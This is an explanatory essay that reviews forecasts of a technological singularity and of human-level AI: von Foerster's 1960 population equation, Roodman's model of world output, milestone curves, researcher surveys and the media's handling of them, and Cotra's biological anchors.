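Students of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people are different because they can communicate and join forces against nature, so that a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

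N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a b of about 1.01, which makes the growth rate almost proportional to population. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Naming a Friday was a joke, since the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 1.79 × 10^11 by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people.

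| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion (1 January) | 8.3 billion |

Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026) calls the first three decades of this record impressive. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the formula did better than professional demographers, whose projections in the 1960s and 1970s were repeatedly too low. Population fell behind the curve only around 1993.

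The formula failed because population growth had begun to slow decades earlier. It requires population to grow at 0.99 / (2026.87 − t) in year t, which is 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, by the figures in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then declined. People had fewer children as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took jobs, and more families lived in cities. Growth in the 1960s was well above what the formula required, so population moved ahead of the curve, which took about thirty years to catch up.

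Even without that decline, the formula would have failed before 2026. A birth rate of 50 per thousand people is close to the highest any country has recorded. If the whole world had that rate and nobody died, population would grow by 5% a year, but the formula requires faster growth from 2007 onwards.

Whether von Foerster believed his forecast is disputed. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population. But SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that when mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work absurd, he and his coauthors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and says he wanted to show that simple extrapolation is hopeless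 for a system that can regulate itself. The paper itself proposes such regulation, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. Global birth rates did fall by slightly more than half, mostly through the choices of individual families. Von Foerster was also right that food production would largely keep up, as DeGeurin (2026) points out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

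Rocha was replying to an essay that the economist Javier Birchenall published in *Science* in October 2026. Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He notes that an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He also calculates that if the world's population shrank at Japan's current rate of 0.77% a year, the last person would disappear on Tuesday 5 May 3108. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that he recommends the same caution about AI, whose rapid progress may be real without leading to endless acceleration.

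Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where many of them were thinking about AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). An intelligence explosion would resemble the 1960 population equation in one respect, because both involve feedback in which growth speeds up as its product accumulates. The population example shows that such feedback can operate for centuries and then stop within a decade.

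### Roodman's model of world output

Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth, partly because poor countries have been catching up with rich ones. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, therefore fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He considers output a better guide than population to how much people can innovate. The last figure in the series is $73.6 trillion. The early figures are very rough, and the first, $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

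A smooth hyperbola cannot represent shocks like the Black Death or the world wars, so Roodman added random ones with stochastic calculus, the mathematics that traders use to price options. In his model, output at each moment grows at a rate that depends on its current size, plus a random push up or down. Each push changes the size from which later growth starts, so a plague delays later growth. He estimated the strength of the feedback and of the shocks from the historical data, then simulated 10,000 histories, giving each one slightly different parameters because the data do not determine them exactly.

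Even with randomness, Roodman's model makes infinite output almost inevitable when it starts from 2019, though he had hoped randomness would make it only a possibility. The chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69, and the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. When the model starts from 10,000 BCE, the median date is 1527, but individual runs vary enormously, with one exploding by 3000 BCE and others still not exploding by 5000 CE.

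The range of 2031 to 2063 assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman tested that assumption. For each date in his data, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the model's simulations. If the model were correct, the results would be spread evenly between high and low. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least nine-tenths of the simulations, and the four most recent results, all since 1990, were low. Growth therefore seems to change pace for several decades at a time, which the model cannot reproduce because its shocks are independent. The date of 2047 depends on the current slow period ending.

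The world economy has been growing at roughly 3% a year, more slowly than Roodman's fitted line predicts. The line passes through $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion in 2046, which implies a growth rate of about 1.8 / (2047 − t) in year t, or 8.5% in 2026. If the economy has grown at 3% since 2019, the formula for the time left moves the explosion from 2047 to about 2051, and each further year of 3% growth delays it by about another half a year.

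Still, Roodman has a better reason than a good fit for taking the curve seriously. In the growth models that economists learn from Robert Solow, technology improves at a fixed rate that the economy doesn't affect, and this assumption keeps growth steady. Roodman lets societies invest in technology as they do in factories. Suppose that an economy doubles its labor, capital and skills, and also doubles its technology, meaning how much it gets out of each input. Output then quadruples. With four times as much to invest, the economy can triple everything in the next generation, which multiplies output by nine. So output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, and the growth rate keeps rising. (Whether AI would strengthen this feedback is a separate question, which economists have modeled directly.)

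Roodman does not expect infinite output, because real innovations take time to spread. An actual economy would take a finite number of steps and end up very large. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to the model, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable in the long run and might "spike or plunge", and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion. He presents 2047 as a property of the fitted curve and makes no forecast for that year.

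Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted both population and economic data in 2001, put the singularity near 2050, and interpreted it in a similar way. In a passage that Roodman quotes, they describe mathematical singularities as idealizations that signal an abrupt change of regime. This is a sensible way to read an impossible result, but it makes the date much less informative. World population did go through a change of regime in the 1960s, six decades before the date in the equation.

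### Dates from lists of milestones

Some forecasters track turning points in history instead of population or economic output. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, combined thirteen sources into a list of 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet, and Kurzweil used it in 2005 as evidence of acceleration. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, drew up a similar list. Andrey Korotayev later fitted hyperbolas to lists of this kind and found that the curves run to infinity in the late 2020s.

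These dates come from the gaps between milestones. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, the milestones converge on a finite date, as the doublings did in the hyperbolic column of the first table. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) dates the most recent milestones on his list to about 1461 (the Renaissance and printing), 1777 (the industrial revolution), 1900 (modern physics, cars and aircraft), 1950 (the transistor and the structure of DNA) and 1995 (the Internet and the human genome). The gaps are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years.

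A rough calculation shows how much the predicted date depends on the last milestone included. If a forecaster stops at 1950, the gaps have shrunk by an average factor of 0.40, so the remaining ones add up to 50 × 0.40 / 0.60, or 33 years, which puts the singularity in 1983. With the 1995 milestone included, the average factor is 0.52, the remaining gaps add up to 49 years, and the date is 2044. Counting the current wave of AI as a further milestone in 2023 moves it to about 2057. A fit to the whole list would be less volatile, but the last few gaps always have a large influence on the date.

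Choosing the milestones also takes judgment. People remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so they may divide the last few centuries into more turning points. Some of the acceleration would then come from how people write history. Combining thirteen lists does not remove this bias if all the compilers share it.

Modis himself rejects the singularity. He assumes that all the milestones were equally important, and measures the complexity each one added by dividing this importance by the time until the next one. An exponential curve and an S-shaped curve both fit the results, but they give very different dates for the next five milestones.

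| Milestone | Exponential curve | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis argues that nothing comparable to the Internet or nuclear energy has happened since the 1990s, so the exponential curve has failed and the pace of change is now at its maximum. The exponential curve does look wrong, since it predicts five such events between 2009 and 2021 and nobody would name five. However, his milestones are clusters of events that can span decades, so nobody could have told five of them apart within twelve years. He suggests that the milestone for 2033 will be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and biotechnology. AI has already changed enough that a future historian might date that milestone to the early 2020s, which is too late for the exponential curve and about ten years too early for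 his.

His case for the S-curve is also thin. He reports that the two curves fit the data about equally well except at the latest point, where the exponential is too high. That point depends on the 45 years between 1950 and 1995. Adding a milestone in the 1970s, for the microprocessor and genetic engineering, would weaken his evidence that change has stopped accelerating.

### Curves that bend before they reach infinity

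The standard objection to all runaway curves is that growth meets limits. In its simplest form, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls as N approaches a ceiling M:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M)

While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. Growth is fastest when N reaches half of M, then slows. World population did not follow a single logistic curve, because its growth rate rose for centuries before it fell. Describing the whole record requires joining a hyperbola to another curve.

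In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) shows where hyperbolic growth ended by plotting 1/N instead of N, where N is world population. This turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The data lie close to such a line from about 1800 to 2000, and the line would reach zero in 2030, but the data bend away from it after 2000. To match the bend, he replaces the time left, t_s − t, with the square root of (t_s − t)² + 32², which cannot reach zero. In the resulting model, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

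The United Nations (UN) puts the 2026 world population at about 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion, and expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but these too should have passed his maximum by now if population has kept growing by about 70 million a year since 2023. His formula also implies growth of only 0.4% in 2026, about half the real rate. He seems right that population no longer follows a hyperbola, but wrong about how sharply growth would turn into decline. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza smoothed the same kind of hyperbola with another formula, in which population levels off and never falls.

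Yakovenko argues that the curve bends because population growth cannot keep speeding up once its time scale is as short as a human life. That is plausible for people, who take decades to grow up and have children, but it gives no reason to expect a limit for AI at the same point, because developers can copy software in minutes.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied S-curves to AI itself. They modeled the total number of notable AI systems built by each year from 1950 to 2023 as the sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research. In their fit, the third wave, based on deep learning, grows fastest in 2024 and fades between about 2035 and 2040. The number of AI papers posted online since 2008 gave almost the same date for the fastest growth. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future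 unless new theory starts another wave.

Their fitted curve implies about 96 new notable systems a year at the peak in 2024, 93 in 2026, 65 in 2030, 28 in 2035 and 10 in 2040. A drop of 3% by 2026 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation, so the number of new systems cannot yet show whether their forecast is wrong. But AI's abilities show no sign of slowing. In 2026, AI systems carried out long programming projects and original mathematical research that were beyond any system from 2023, the last year in the data.

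The two observations can both be true, because the number of AI systems does not measure what they can do. If a few companies released fewer models, each far more capable than the last, the count would level off even while the field advanced faster than ever. One of the paper counts also looks wrong, because the fitted curve puts the fastest growth in language-processing research in 2022, but ChatGPT, which set off the boom in language models, only came out at the end of that year.

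The fitted ceiling is also unreliable. In 2023 the third wave had reached only about 42% of it, and before the halfway point, a logistic curve with a much higher ceiling and a later midpoint can look almost identical. Small changes in the data can therefore shift the estimate of when the wave fades by many years. The model allows for new waves but cannot predict when they will start, so it cannot rule out a fourth before 2040.

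### How the choice of curve sets the date

Jin and colleagues' own comparison shows that the data may do little to settle whether the field is about to slow down, as the S-curves imply, or is approaching a critical point. One alternative they tested was a log-periodic power law, a formula that researchers have used for financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates in waves towards a fixed critical date. For the total number of AI systems, it accounts for 99.95% of the variation, against 99.96% for the three S-curves. The S-curves have a smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%. But the scores are practically tied, at 168.9 and 168.6, on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower.

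Even curves of the same family can give very different dates. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the 1960 equation, suggests changing the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17, which still fits reasonably well and moves doomsday to about 2100. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette could fit the population data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 by adjusting the exponent between 0.88 and 1.14.

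The choice of period matters even more. Yakovenko's curve for population before 1700 also runs to infinity, but not until 3130. In his view, the industrial revolution and fossil fuels then moved humanity onto a steeper curve, with a singularity eleven centuries earlier. Von Foerster and his co-authors had calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, but on Yakovenko's figures a forecast made in her reign would have been wrong by about a thousand years.

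In *What Demographic Prediction Can and Cannot Achieve*, Pielke describes the same problem in modern population forecasting. He and three colleagues found that the choice of model accounts for nearly all the variation in long-run projections, while assumptions about fertility account for only about 2%. Projections for 2075 can differ by tens of billions of people.

Forecasters can do better by checking whether the feedback behind a curve still holds, as well as how closely the curve fits the data. The 1960 equation assumes that a larger population grows faster. That stopped being true in the 1960s, and the change was visible in the growth rate, although the total population stayed close to the curve until about 1993. For AI, the corresponding check is whether better AI is measurably speeding up the development of the next systems.

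## Surveys of AI researchers that gave dates near 2040

Two surveys of AI researchers gave dates close to 2040 for human-level AI. A poll from 2012 and 2013 gave 2040, and answers collected at the end of 2024 gave 2042. News stories have presented results like these as dates for the singularity rather than for human-level AI.

### The polls of 2012 and 2013

The earlier date comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford. They sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied.

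| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
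| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

The questionnaire used the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead of familiar terms such as "singularity", which might have associated it with a particular camp. The term meant a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their median estimates were 2022 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

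People who had attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. They gave 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040, while the other groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050. The mean year for a 50% chance was much later, 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled it up. Neither the median nor the mean includes the seven people who ticked "never".

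Müller and Bostrom worried that skeptics had not answered their survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, told them he would not answer "such a biased questionnaire". They emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to urge them to reply, and three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to rule it out.

Respondents also estimated how soon after human-level AI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. If human-level AI arrived in 2040, the chance of superintelligence would be 10% by 2042 and 75% by 2070. The poll therefore does not support a singularity around 2040, even if "singularity" means only superintelligence.

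### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts reached a broader group by writing to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in later rounds, in a leading journal. It has run its survey four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analyzes the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the 2016 round.

These surveys define high-level machine intelligence much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do. It exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work, whereas Müller and Bostrom's definition requires only most professions. Respondents estimate when this will become feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. A separate question covers when machines could take over every occupation.

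| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey led by Baobao Zhang, found similar stability, with a 50% chance by 2060. Among participants who had also answered in 2016, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076.

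The date then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts had widened its pool from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers, so the larger pool does not explain the change. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general sense of how capable AI could become more than their forecasts for specific tasks.

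AI Impacts did not publish the answers from December 2024 until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom had found similar figures a decade earlier. Respondents also judged the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about even odds of being broadly correct.

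### Surveys from 2026

Two surveys from 2026 give very different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected in April and May from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

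Headlines tend to omit that condition. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would then reach 50% in the late 2050s.

Under the panel's definition, an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The forecast is for when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so it also includes the time experts would take to agree.

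In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer falls between 2029 and 2031. Here AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much lower standard than outperforming professionals in every office job. Yet 52.4% said reaching it would require a fundamental breakthrough.

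The latest medians range from about 2030 to 2050, or later without the panel's condition. The surveys' definitions and samples differ too much for the gap between these medians to show how much researchers' views changed during 2026. The AI Impacts series is the best guide to change over time because it repeats nearly the same questions, but its newest answers are two years old.

### How single answers become one date

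In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three estimates, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's estimates to get a probability for every year. They then average each year's probabilities across respondents and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The combined date is the year by which the researchers' average probability reaches 50%, whereas Müller and Bostrom reported the median of the dates people gave. Suppose five researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 95%, 80%, 60%, 10% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2047. The median date would be earlier, because the middle researcher already puts the chance by 2047 at 60%.

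*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tested how much such choices affect the results. AI Impacts used gamma distributions, which are curves with two parameters and often cannot pass through three points. One researcher had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Across the whole sample, however, a more flexible curve gave almost the same result. Taking the median probability instead of the average made a larger difference.

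Adamczewski was more concerned that the published graphs hide how much researchers disagree. The narrow shaded band shows uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. When he combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for full automation by 2048.

The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and estimated the years, while the others were given fixed years and estimated the probabilities. In 2023, the first method gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the second gave the same chance by 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two.

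### Tasks and occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecast date more than any other difference in wording. In 2023 it moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Respondents answered the question about all occupations after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that last job may have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

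Adamczewski treats the two as versions of one question. He weights them equally and, using medians, gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Preferring 2047 to 2073 means trusting the answers about tasks more, and the survey gives no reason to do so.

The wording of the question changes the predicted date by about five times as much as the date changed between 2022 and 2023, so any single year from these surveys is weak evidence. The trend is more reliable, because researchers gave earlier dates for both tasks and occupations in 2023, and again in 2024.

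### Who answers, and how well they forecast

About 15% of the researchers who received these surveys replied in 2023, and 10% in 2024. Grace defended the method in *FAQ* in October 2025. In 2023, AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so the forecast date would have been earlier if more of them had replied.

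Selection can have a much larger effect when a survey polls people at a conference. Müller and Bostrom also reported a vote at a 2006 Dartmouth College meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of 123 participants, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Three years later, 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. AI had changed too little between the two meetings to explain the difference.

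Even a perfectly representative sample of researchers might forecast badly, because forecasting a whole field takes different skills from knowing one's own specialty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Researchers do have a track record on smaller advances, and recently they have been too cautious. In 2023 they expected 33 of 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years. One of the other six was proving publishable mathematical theorems, which AI systems were doing by 2026.

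The 2026 panel made a similar mistake. Its median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. He found that AI experts did better than the public and specialist forecasters but still underestimated progress. This is a reason to shift their AGI dates earlier, though underestimating progress on software tasks does not show how far off their forecasts are for surgery or house wiring.

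A well-known criticism is that experts have no special insight. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who later scored Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had failed.

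In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet when they compared experts with non-experts. They took it to show whether the person making a prediction was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert judgment rather than on a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. The correction removes their evidence that experts and non-experts predict alike, but it does not show that experts predict well.

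The clustering at 15 to 25 years did not depend on that column, but the surveys fit that pattern poorly. If researchers always said "about twenty years", the predicted date would get one year later every year. In the AI Impacts series, the time remaining until a 50% chance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Most of the Dartmouth participants in 2006 chose more than fifty years or never. Some recent answers do fall between 15 and 25 years, but that is because researchers moved their predicted dates earlier.

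### From survey answers to singularity headlines

Writers first lose detail when they choose which of the survey's questions to report. VentureBeat put the 2023 result for tasks in its headline and the result for occupations further down. Adamczewski looked at twenty academic articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for full automation. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both dates.

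A compilation by AIMultiple, a technology research firm, has grown from 1,700 opinions in 2024 to 10,000 in November 2026. The 2024 version, *When will singularity happen?*, described the singularity as "also called Artificial General Intelligence", which removes the distinction between human-level AI and what might follow it. By May 2025, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* reported that current surveys of AI researchers predicted AGI "around 2040". The latest large survey then available had given 2047, an even-odds date, for tasks and 2116 for occupations. His summary left out the later date and the even odds.

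The total of 10,000 overstates the evidence. In the November 2026 version of *AGI/Singularity*, Dilmegani counts 3,900 forecasts from prediction markets and forecasting sites, about events as different as passing a Turing test and OpenAI achieving AGI. The page lists 550 participants for the Müller and Bostrom polls, but that was roughly the number invited. It also lists 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, as his date for AGI. The summary now puts AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Most of the researcher surveys on the page still give a date between 2047 and 2061 for a 50% chance of AGI, so the earlier date must come mainly from markets and entrepreneurs.

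Journalists then simplified the compilation further. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, based on a version with about 8,600 predictions, opens by reporting that scientists generally expect "the AI singularity" before 2040, but later gives a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2061. It also reports that the 2023 survey suggested AGI "by 2040 at the latest", when the survey actually gave a 50% chance by 2047. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) kept the 50% chance but repeated the incorrect 2040 date.

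The most extreme version is a blog post, intuitivefred888's *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025). The six-month figure came from one person, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to the post, most respondents in the compilation expected AGI within the next 50 years.

Old survey answers have also been presented as new. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* (2025) described the 2023 survey as newly released because the journal version came out in October 2025. Müller and Bostrom had posted their paper on a preprint server that August, with a 2025 date. Readers who saw both that autumn could easily have mistaken answers from 2012 and 2023 for the field's current view. AI Impacts had not yet published the answers from December 2024.

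## Forecasts built on computing power and measured AI progress

Unlike survey respondents, forecasters who build a model have to show how they reached a date, so others can later check which number was wrong. The best-known model of 2020 predicted AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution around 2050, and most of its error came from a single growth rate. Newer models start from what AI systems can already do, and the team behind one of the most widely discussed now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027.

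### Estimating the requirement from biology

The forecast of 2050 comes from *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Kurzweil had estimated the computing needed to run a mind. Cotra also started from the brain, but estimated the far larger amount needed to train one.

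Nobody knew that number, so Cotra took several estimates from biology and called them anchors. She estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. A person has lived about 10^9 seconds by age 32, so growing up takes a brain about 10^24 operations. She based the lifetime anchor on this figure but raised it to about 10^28 because neural networks seem to learn less efficiently than children.

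The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat all of natural selection. Over the past billion years, roughly 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, most of them tiny worms whose nervous systems perform about 10^4 operations per second. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is on the order of 10^41 operations.

The genome anchor treats DNA as a compact program produced by evolution. It assumes a network with roughly as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, which is scored only after years of activity, as an animal is. The other three anchors assume a network that runs about as fast as a brain. Cotra estimated how many training examples it would need by extrapolating from existing networks. The computation needed for each example depends on the "horizon", the time the network must act before anyone can tell whether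 it did well.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Her central estimate of the computation required was near 10^35 operations, about a trillion times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

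### Working one anchor through to a year

The date at which a requirement can be met depends on three trends. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, cheaper chips increase the number a dollar buys, and budgets grow. For the anchor with a horizon of hours or days, Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two years until it had fallen by a factor of a thousand. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020 and that this number would double every two and a half years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double every two years until it reached 1% of US output.

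The table runs those assumptions forward, with the US economy growing at 3% a year.

| Year | Operations needed | Operations per dollar | Largest budget | Operations it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 9 × 10^32 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 |
| 2035 | 2 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^19 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 |
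| 2045 | 3 × 10^31 | 10^20 | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10^31 |

The last column overtakes the second in about 2044. On similar assumptions, training becomes affordable in about 2028 under the lifetime anchor and in about 2063 under the anchor with the longest horizon. The weighted average of all the anchors has a median near 2050. These dates estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, and building it and putting it to use would take longer.

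Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and had seen AI advance faster than she expected. Oddly, the cumulative probability rises by almost four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only one a year in the 2040s, which seems to imply that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, it is unlikely to arrive soon afterward.

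### Guesses about the brain, and one bad growth rate

Critics complained that the anchors were guesses spread over thirteen orders of magnitude. The economist David Roodman, who also built the model of world output that explodes in 2047, reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach, which gives each rival hypothesis some weight. If the evolution anchor is right, the lifetime anchor is wrong by a factor of ten trillion, and an average of the two matches neither.

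Scott Alexander replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the choice of anchor mattered surprisingly little. The extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one with a horizon of hours or days barely changes the result. Fast growth also reduces the effect of errors, as Kurzweil argued about his own estimate for the brain. If the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of 10.7 each year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by about three years.

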